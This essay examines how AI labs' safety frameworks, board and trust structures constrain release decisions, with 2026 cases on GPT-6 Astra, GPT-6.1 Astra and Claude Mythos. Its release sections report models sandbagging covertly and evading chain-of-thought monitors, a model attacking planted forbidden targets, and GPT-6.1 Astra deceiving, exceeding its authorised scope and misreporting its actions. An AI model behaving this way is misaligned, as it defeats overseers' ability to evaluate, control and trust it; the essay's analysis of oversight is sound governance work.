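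Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the Risk Report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. But if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing out that other companies' models already pose similar risks, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report. The law and AI specialist Kevin Frazier recalled no explicit requirement for Anthropic to defer to its board over a dangerous model, which is right except in this case. Here the trustees have their own veto and do not have to act through the directors they elect.

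It is uncertain how often they could use it. The comparison with other companies must play "a major role" in the decision, and the chief executive and the officer would presumably be the first to judge whether it does. Risk Reports also appear every three to six months, not with each model. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the policy is unclear on whether a release between two reports would have to wait for the board and the Trust.

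The policy is stronger on records. Anthropic must share the full report with at least 200 employees, and staff can report breaches anonymously. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees raising safety concerns in public. If a chief executive approved a weak argument, a fairly large number of well-informed employees would therefore be able to see it.

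### How the companies change their frameworks

A leader who dislikes a requirement can try to have it changed. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT", the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Amodei, the chief executive, therefore cannot rewrite the policy alone. The Trust can elect directors, but it otherwise has only a right to be consulted, and the procedure does not provide for directors to propose a stricter policy.

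Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. Even a month's waiting period would give employees and outside experts time to object.

Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes strengthened outside scrutiny, such as the one in April 2026 that allowed the Trust to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. Others gave the company more discretion, such as the October 2024 change that replaced tests specified in advance with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from a threshold. Anthropic explained that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

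In the same 2024 revision, Anthropic changed a rule it had broken. The rule required evaluations every three months, and Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one set three days late. The delay was trivial, and few companies would have mentioned it. But Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one had led to hurried testing.

OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025 and announced the new version on the day it was dated. Until then, according to Fortune (2025), the company had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Now it may release a model with High capabilities if the safeguards are sufficient. The old and new rules differ less than this suggests, because OpenAI had already taken its safeguards into account when it measured risk under the old rule. Fortune reported that AI safety experts were divided on the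 new framework. Several praised its clearer categories and its new attention to models that evade safeguards.

OpenAI plans to revise its Preparedness Framework again. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI considered the original text, mostly written in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack by themselves. OpenAI published a separate document on legal compliance in May 2026, but it described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

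As the August announcement illustrates, a framework is most likely to look inadequate when a model has just reached one of the framework's upper thresholds, which is also when a leader has the strongest commercial reason to loosen it. OpenAI announced extra precautions, including a pause in some training, along with the planned revision. But an outsider who saw only the word "update" could not have told whether the company was tightening or relaxing its rules.

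### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic made the most disputed amendment so far in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says the original policy committed Anthropic to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

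A footnote to that commitment let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. Pausing was still the default, and Anthropic would have had to justify departing from it.

Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, reversed this. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of other companies from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Most of the demanding requirements are in the second group, and the company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

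Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, in which each party's effort achieves much less unless the others make it too. The danger to society depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic stopped to build better safeguards while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The world might then be less safe than if Anthropic had continued. Anthropic also argues that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests and safeguards much more capable models will need.

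Anthropic replaced the old commitment with the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for improving its safeguards. The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic promises to grade its progress openly and to try not to weaken goals merely because it has failed to meet them. In April, after readers pointed out unclear language, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it considered this appropriate.

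That addition is welcome but changes little, because a company can already hold back its own model without a rule. The old commitment mattered in case Anthropic's leaders wanted to continue before the safeguards were ready, and the new policy leaves that decision largely to their judgement.

One objection is that Anthropic gave up the promise before keeping it had required any sacrifice. The company writes that the situation it fears, in which it would pause while careless rivals advanced, "has not yet arisen". Anyone who joined Anthropic or trusted it because of the promise has now learned that the company could drop it once keeping it seemed likely to put the company at a disadvantage. This is the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described, and it makes Anthropic's remaining promises somewhat less believable. But Anthropic changed the policy openly and explained why, which is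 better than keeping a promise on paper that it no longer intended to honour.

A second objection applies to any comparison with rivals. Two months before the revision, Stelling, Murray and colleagues warned in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. Each company could truthfully cite the others as its reason for going ahead.

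Most AI companies probably believe they are more responsible than their competitors, so if the argument about careless rivals justifies Anthropic in continuing, it justifies the others as well. Anthropic would need independent evidence that its presence at the frontier makes AI safer, and its leaders are badly placed to judge this because their company's value depends on the answer.

Anthropic's position is still stronger than critics of broken promises may think. A lone pause, like a lone veto, achieves little if a rival soon releases something equally dangerous. Promises that depend on what others do can also support cooperation, as they do in tariff treaties, but only if the other parties can see when the promises apply.

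### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic still has two commitments to delay a model, both limited to "highly capable" models, those it concludes have crossed the threshold for automated research. The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match better safeguards that a rival has adopted at similar cost, but it does not promise to delay a model to do so.

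Suppose that Anthropic and one careless rival both have highly capable models. The first commitment does not apply because Anthropic has no lead, and the second does not apply because not every competitor has the risk under control. One careless company is therefore enough to free Anthropic from both commitments, in the situation where the public would most want someone to stop. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing even then. It would also need the approval of the board and the Trust if it relied heavily on the comparison with its rival, so their veto matters more than its place in a list of procedures suggests.

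The commitments do not cover a model that crosses only the thresholds for chemical or biological weapons. For such a model, Anthropic relies on its plan to maintain and extend its current protections.

OpenAI's competitor clause, by contrast, lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI must first confirm that the overall danger has actually changed and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase it further. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

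These conditions are better than a bare right to match competitors, and the duty to acknowledge the change would alert outsiders to a possible test case. Critics still objected to the clause in 2025. To see why, suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate ten on some scale and a careless rival releases a similar model with safeguards that rate three. OpenAI could go down to four and still be more protective. If other companies had the same clause, they could all go down to four as well, and the least careful company would have set the standard for everyone.

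The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI makes that assessment itself. The condition may also be easy to meet, because once one dangerous model is freely available, another adds less danger than the first did, even if its safeguards are poor. The competitor clause lets a rival's release affect how well OpenAI must protect its own model, even though the fixed 2021 baseline prevents that release from affecting whether the model counts as dangerous.

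Both companies would prefer common rules to these private calculations. Anthropic recommends regulation by third parties, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards in November 2026.

### What a grade for a framework can show

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

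Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
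| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is largest for governance. Measuring the danger of a new model may require science that does not exist yet, but a company can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor next month, as other industries have for decades. Yet the median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Only Anthropic, which scored 75 per cent, described such a post in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

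The study also found much of the discretion seen in these three frameworks. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Some frameworks had become weaker over time without a clear justification.

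Anthropic's score of 34 per cent measures how much of a particular ideal appears in its written policy. It does not show that Anthropic's models are twice as safe as those of a company that scored 17. The ideal comes from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and others. Campos is also one of the graders, so the graders were partly marking companies against their own recommendations. Another group could reasonably weight the criteria differently. The score predates Anthropic's February 2026 revision, so it applies to a policy that still contained the commitment to pause.

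Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect practice, and that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were. A cautious company could score badly because its document was carelessly drafted, and even an excellent document could be waived when it got in the way of a launch. Companies might also learn to raise their scores by adding the sentences that graders look for, without changing their practice.

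A low grade is more informative about accountability. Nobody can show that a company accepted too much risk if it never stated how much it would accept, or that the wrong person decided if it never named a final decision-maker. Its compliance record may be perfect for the reason Downs and his co-authors gave: it promised so little.

Evidence of how a company behaves has to come from inside it. Anthropic has promised to commission a third-party review about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewer could find out whether the Responsible Scaling Officer approved a report before a launch or signed it afterwards, which someone who only grades documents cannot do. The review does not cover whether approving the report was a good decision.

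## Release decisions on record

Between April and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI delayed, restricted or shelved several of their most capable models and published some of their reasons. These are the best-documented release decisions so far, but none clearly meets the test described earlier, which is whether a rule or the leader's wishes prevail when the two conflict. In some cases no rule applied, and in the others the leaders seem to have accepted the outcome.

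### GPT-6 Astra

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had never rated a model above High. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

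OpenAI's framework calls for halting development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI paused only the internal activities on Astra that fell short of its new security controls. On 18 August a significant number of those activities were still paused, and OpenAI was moving safety research to the new secure environments first. Whether this counts as a halt depends on whether OpenAI had already specified its safeguards.

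A pause in training around the same time had a different cause. After a security incident in July that did not involve Astra, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards) for two weeks. It held back larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August. On 1 September, four days later, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. The pause is therefore better evidence of how OpenAI reacts to a security incident than of the effect of its threshold.

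During the slowdown, OpenAI said it wanted to release Astra eventually, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). It also had commercial reasons to hurry. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales for cyberdefence as a critical source of revenue. The company also believed that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), so every week of delay shortened the time it could sell what it saw as the better product.

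But Altman supported the slowdown in public. In a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, he wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety" and alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. That describes a judgement by the company's leaders, whereas Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* presented the same slowdown as something the framework required. Both can be true, but if Altman would have slowed down anyway, the framework made little difference.

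Altman's staff may also have limited his choices. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left OpenAI if there had been no pause. Several senior people had recently left, including the head of safety systems and the head of ethics. Weber thought rulers depend on their staffs in this way. Altman would depend on his even if OpenAI had no framework.

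The cyber finding can have delayed the release by four weeks at most, because OpenAI reached it on 6 August and released the model on 3 September. A spokesperson told reporters that the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", partly because of the pause after the incident and partly because OpenAI took extra time over safety. The original release date is not public. OpenAI estimated that one of its precautions, the new monitoring, used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

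The decision to release GPT-6 Astra followed the procedure in the framework. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and precautions, staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. The card's account of the decision leaves out the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which had the power to halt the release.

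OpenAI had good evidence that the safeguards had improved. In tests where attackers tried to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers also planted forbidden targets near a difficult task to see whether a model would attack them instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI did not say what score would have been too low for release, so an outsider cannot tell whether a refusal rate of 80 per cent would have kept Astra off the market or only added more caveats.

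The threshold had a clearer effect on the terms of the release. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI gave access first to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days". It kept the strongest hacking capabilities for a small group of testers who protect critical infrastructure, and planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. With its ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to build a working demonstration of an attack, compared with 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue access.

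The Critical threshold set conditions on the release and probably delayed it, but did not stop it. For a few weeks the rule forbade a release that OpenAI's leaders wanted to make eventually, and they waited. This is some evidence that the threshold constrains them. The evidence would be much stronger if Altman had argued for an earlier date and lost.

OpenAI slowed down while it still had a rule requiring it to halt, whereas Anthropic, which had dropped its pause commitment in February, carried on. Days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic argued that pausing its own most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. But OpenAI might well have paused without a rule, because it had also suffered the more serious security incident, and Altman had said that its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

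### Releasing Astra despite doubts about monitoring

OpenAI released Astra knowing it was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Companies watch for bad behaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over what this text revealed.

In one experiment, staff told Astra to sandbag, or deliberately do badly, on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught less than 11 per cent of the questions on which Astra sandbagged, compared with nearly all of those on which GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

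The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Astra had capabilities that could let it evade monitoring. But the institute did not have time to finish testing how easy Astra was to monitor when it worked as an agent, carrying out long tasks by itself.

None of this required OpenAI to hold the model back, because its framework has no threshold for how easy a model is to monitor. OpenAI responded by adding more monitoring and disclosing the problem.

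Releasing the model was still defensible. The worst results came from tests in which staff had instructed Astra to deceive them, and in most tests of its ordinary behaviour it followed its instructions better than GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning caught every attack on one of the planted targets. Doubts were documented, but there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI opposed the release because of them, let alone that an objection was overruled.

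The finding matters for the thresholds too, because a threshold only works if the tests measure what a model can do. OpenAI judged that Astra was below the High level for self-improvement and below the Critical level for biology. A model that can hide its abilities could make such judgments wrong, and those judgments spare a company further precautions. The experiment shows that the people applying the rule had less reliable evidence than before, though it does not show that Astra hid anything in those tests. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that the absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable everywhere.

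### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI abandoned a planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement, especially in handling tasks without human help. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

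Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company shelved the model because it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model also did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported its own actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

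The "bar" was therefore a standard for alignment and not one of the published thresholds. OpenAI had some standard of this kind before it shelved the model. In August it announced that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. By early September it had raised its alignment thresholds and introduced "blocking" alignment evaluations, which a model in the Astra line had to pass before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. But the public does not know what score GPT-6.1 needed, or whether anyone had written that score down before the results came in.

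A simple rule would be that no model may be worse than the one it replaces. This would be hard to manipulate, because the older model's results are already on record. If OpenAI had such a rule, it did not apply it to everything, since it had just released GPT-6 Astra, which was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone had to decide that a model could be released if it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, but not if it was worse at staying within scope. There may be good reasons for this distinction, but OpenAI's published framework does not contain it.

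It is also unclear who decided. Jain explained the decision, but Altman or the foundation's Safety and Security Committee may have made it. If Altman no longer wanted the launch after seeing the results, he used his discretion cautiously. If he still wanted it and Jain or the committee prevented it, this would be the best evidence so far that someone at OpenAI can stop him.

The planned October date shows that OpenAI's leaders had wanted to release the model, but not that they still wanted to after seeing the tests. They had commercial reasons to change their minds. Customers who give an AI agent access to their files and accounts do not want one that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI also had no urgent need to release another model, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September and two other GPT-6 models the week before the cancellation.

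Still, abandoning a launch a few weeks before its date is harder than promising to be careful. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit for its "seemingly unilateral" decision, but he objects that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The public record supports at least part of this objection. Nobody outside OpenAI is known to have required the decision, and if its leaders had judged the same results acceptable, they would not have breached any published threshold.

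### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and was unusually explicit that no rule required it to. Early signs in training had suggested that the model would be very capable. Before allowing wide internal use of an early version, Anthropic ran a 24-hour check, its first of this kind, on whether the model might damage the company's own systems. Staff began using the model on 24 February.

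On the same day, Anthropic announced the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that removed the old commitment to pause. The company gave other reasons for the change, and the timing does not show that it changed the policy for this model. But some of the people revising the rules probably knew that an unusually powerful model was coming.

Further testing showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Anthropic worried that attackers would benefit if everyone had access, so it gave the model only to a few partners, for defensive work. In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic wrote that its decision not to make the model generally available "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

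The policy's thresholds did not require Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview and would not have stopped its leaders from selling the model to everyone. None of the four thresholds covers hacking. Anthropic judged the catastrophic risks under the policy to be low, and it wrote that the risk from novel weapons would stay low even with general release.

Readers have disagreed about how damaging this is. In a discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected to the conclusion that the policy "has failed to gate this release". This reader offered a more charitable interpretation, that Anthropic meant only that the model posed a specific threat, not the more general danger of an overly powerful AI for which the policy exists. That may well be what Anthropic meant, but the policy still falls short as a limit on release, because one would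 want a release rule to cover a specific threat serious enough to keep a model off the market. OpenAI's framework had a cyber threshold, which Astra reached four months later.

In the earlier table's terms, the rule permitted release and the leaders wanted to hold the model back. Nobody is known to have tried to force a wider launch, so the case does not test how secure the leaders' discretion was. It does show that they were willing to forgo general sales of Anthropic's best model, at least for a while. Anthropic wrote simply that "we decided" on the restricted release. The Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say on the accompanying risk analysis, but it did not lead to the restriction.

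Applying the policy's existing thresholds also took a good deal of interpretation. The novel weapons threshold covered models that could "significantly help" certain groups to create weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes. Anthropic acknowledged that on "a very literal reading" Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help. It instead read the threshold as requiring a major change in what such groups could do, like constant access to a world-leading expert, and concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed it. The policy's July version defines the threshold in roughly this narrower way.

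The narrower reading is sensible, since a threshold that many ordinary models cross would be of little use. But when the literal wording gave an inconvenient answer, Anthropic followed the rule's purpose instead, which is what Schauer warns about in his account of rules. The Supreme Court held the plaintiffs who filed on December 31 to the literal wording. Anthropic did at least state openly that the literal reading was available.

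Anthropic also acknowledged that its evidence was weak. Mythos Preview scored so highly on many of the most objective tests that they were no longer very useful for measuring its limits, and the company relied more on trends and on reports from its own staff. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. So as models improve, the people who apply the thresholds have to use more discretion, even if the policy stays the same.

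### The June release of a model in the same class

Two months later Anthropic put a model of similar ability on general sale. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic released the model in two forms with the same underlying weights. Claude Fable 5 is available to everyone and has additional safeguards that detect requests about subjects such as hacking and biology and pass them to an older, weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 lacks these safeguards and is available only to a small number of trusted partners.

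Mythos 5 scored modestly higher than Mythos Preview in tests of hacking, so the model had not become less dangerous. But Anthropic had become more confident in its safeguards, which it considered extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with this release.

This was a reasonable way to end the restriction, and it resembles what OpenAI did with Astra in September. But OpenAI's framework required safeguards against Astra's hacking abilities before release, whereas no threshold in Anthropic's policy covered hacking abilities. Anthropic's leaders chose to restrict the first model and then chose the conditions for selling the second. They might have made the same decisions under a written rule, but outsiders could then have checked those decisions against it.

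Anthropic had more serious doubts about biology. It judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. A stricter reader of the threshold might have decided that the model had crossed it. Anthropic could still have released Fable 5 on the grounds that its safeguards contained the danger, but that defence would have been easier to criticise.

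One of Fable 5's safeguards detects attempts to use the model to build competing frontier AI systems. Anthropic explained that it did not want to speed up developers whose precautions might be weaker than its own. The safeguard also protects Anthropic's business from its rivals. This does not make the explanation insincere, but a leader's motives are hard to infer from a precaution that is also profitable.

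### Employees' concerns in November 2026

By November, some Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubted that their companies' next models could be released safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff had found these models difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models.

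Researchers and other employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several felt that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. So far they have mostly expressed worries. The report does not describe a launch that an executive ordered and staff opposed, so it does not yet provide a test case.

The sources were anonymous, which makes their claims hard to assess. More than two dozen sources is a lot for a news report, but the two companies have thousands of employees between them, and alarmed people have more reason to talk to a journalist. The executives' public statements also make it harder to see the staff as cautious and the leaders as reckless. Altman had praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had written in favour of slowing the pace. But leaders can support limits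 for everyone and still oppose a delay to their own next model.

In its reply, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. Both companies described what they are willing to do, but neither identified anyone who could make them do it.

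Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This might protect the public from misuse, but rules that apply at release would then not cover the most important decisions. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Unreleased models have already caused some of the industry's worst security incidents. OpenAI's framework covers part of this gap, since it also required safeguards for Astra's internal use.

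A company also gives up less by withholding a model if it can still use the model internally. It loses sales, but it can use the model for its own research. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. If a withheld model is doing work of that quality inside the company, its leaders' willingness to withhold it is weaker evidence that a rule constrained them.

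### The cases compared

| Decision | What the rule required | What leaders are known to have wanted | Who decided | What happened | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | A halt until OpenAI specified safeguards, then sufficient safeguards before release | To release it eventually, though Altman backed the slowdown | OpenAI's leadership, after the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation | A delay of at most four weeks after the cyber finding, then a staged release | The threshold shaped the release and probably delayed it, without a known objection from Altman |
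| GPT-6 Astra, despite weaker monitoring | No threshold covered this | To release it | The same leadership | OpenAI released the model, disclosed the problem and added monitoring | Leaders decide how much a danger counts if it has no threshold |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | An alignment standard that OpenAI has not published | To release it in October; unknown after the test results | Not public | OpenAI shelved it | OpenAI will cancel a planned launch, but it is unclear who can make it do so |
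| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No restriction on general release | To restrict it | Anthropic, without naming individuals | A small number of partners received it | Leaders used their discretion cautiously |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Protections against known weapons; no threshold for hacking | To sell a safeguarded version widely | Anthropic; the policy assigns such decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | General release of one form, restricted release of the other | Leaders also chose the conditions for ending the restriction |
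| Unreleased models, November 2026 | Unknown | Publicly, a slower pace; some staff doubt this | No known release decision | The models remain internal | Staff may resist a launch, but nobody has tested this |

Astra comes closest to a test case. GPT-6.1 might be better evidence if OpenAI explained who made the decision and what Altman thought of it.

### Which decisions outsiders get to see

These cases are not a fair sample of release decisions. Outsiders mostly learn about a model when a company announces it, and a company has little reason to announce a model it has decided not to sell. OpenAI did not confirm that it had shelved GPT-6.1 until The Wall Street Journal reported it. The two delays that Zico Kolter described in court would probably still be secret if Elon Musk had not sued.

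Early refusals are even harder to see. Suppose that for every model that fails its tests shortly before launch, a company abandons nine others months earlier because staff expect them to fail. The rule would have affected ten models, but the public would hear about one at most. A company with a useless rule might abandon the same nine because they were too expensive to run, and outsiders could not tell the two companies apart.

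A leader's private wishes are almost as well hidden. Executives rarely publish the arguments they lost, and once a decision is final they have good reason to present it as their own. Altman's public posts would probably have sounded much the same whether he was comfortable with delaying Astra or had spent weeks pressing for an earlier date.

Companies can also gain from being seen to hold back, because a reputation for caution helps with regulators, nervous customers and researchers who might otherwise leave. In August both companies were preparing for expected stock market listings, and OpenAI gave Axios the news about Astra first. These incentives make publicised restraint more common in the record than it would be in a random sample of release decisions, though the caution may still have been sincere.

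The record is also biased in the other direction, because companies have even less reason to publicise a launch that went ahead over a safety team's objections. Outsiders usually hear of one only if an employee leaks it or testifies about it. It is therefore hard to tell whether the visible cases make these companies look more or less constrained than they are. Minutes of the Safety Advisory Group's meetings, or an email in which a chief executive asked for an earlier launch date, would be better evidence on this than another system card.

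## Companies where one founder holds control

Meta and SpaceX each have a founder who can outvote all the other shareholders combined. Mark Zuckerberg co-founded Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and makes the Muse models, and he is still its chairman and chief executive. Elon Musk founded and runs SpaceX, a rocket company that now also makes the Grok chatbot. No trust or foundation can elect directors against either man's wishes, so their companies give some idea of how models are released when a founder has the final say. The comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic is rough, because the four companies also differ in age, business and the quality of their models.

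### What the votes allow

Zuckerberg holds 61 per cent of Meta's votes with roughly 13 per cent of its shares, according to PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal. He can therefore defeat an ordinary proposal even if every other shareholder supports it. Barchart reports that shareholders rejected a slate of proposals from outside investors at Meta's 2026 annual meeting. The slate included proposals to give every share one vote and to report results separately for each class of stock, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) AGM 2026 summary*. Without separate results, outsiders cannot easily tell how many shareholders other than Zuckerberg wanted a change.

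Musk's AI company, xAI, bought the parent of the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX absorbed xAI on 2 February 2026, as Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing* reports. When SpaceX filed in May to sell shares to the public, Musk held 85.1 per cent of the votes. Most came from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, and he held 93.6 per cent of that class, according to investingLive (2026). In an amended filing, SpaceX told investors that he would still control shareholder votes after the sale. He elects a majority of the directors with his Class B shares alone and the others with his combined votes.

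SpaceX's directors could not dismiss Musk the way OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. According to Fortune (2026), only holders of Class B shares can remove him as chief executive, chairman or board member. Investors who objected to the plan wrote that "as a mathematical matter" he can be dismissed only if he votes against himself. Meta's directors may have more formal power over Zuckerberg, but if they dismissed him, he could use his votes to elect directors who would bring him back. Directors at both companies can still ask awkward questions, put an objection on record, or resign publicly.

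Zuckerberg and Musk also bear very different shares of any loss. Before the sale, Musk owned between 42 per cent and about half of SpaceX, depending on the source. If a bad release reduced each company's value by $10 billion, Zuckerberg would lose about $1.3 billion and Musk more than $4 billion. Both have a financial reason to avoid a disaster, but these losses don't include harm to people who own no shares.

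### Who approves a release at Meta

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* gives the chief executive, Zuckerberg, no stated role in approving a model. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under that officer, decides whether to approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. On paper, Zuckerberg has less say over a release than Altman, who makes the final decision at OpenAI, or Dario Amodei, who shares it with another officer at Anthropic.

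Zuckerberg made Alexandr Wang Chief AI Officer in June 2025 and called him "the most impressive founder of his generation" in a memo that Fortune (2025) quotes. Wang could presumably refuse to approve a model that Zuckerberg wanted to release. But the framework gives him no outside body to turn to, whereas a worried executive at OpenAI could turn to the foundation's safety committee. Meta's board only "provides oversight" of product and regulatory compliance.

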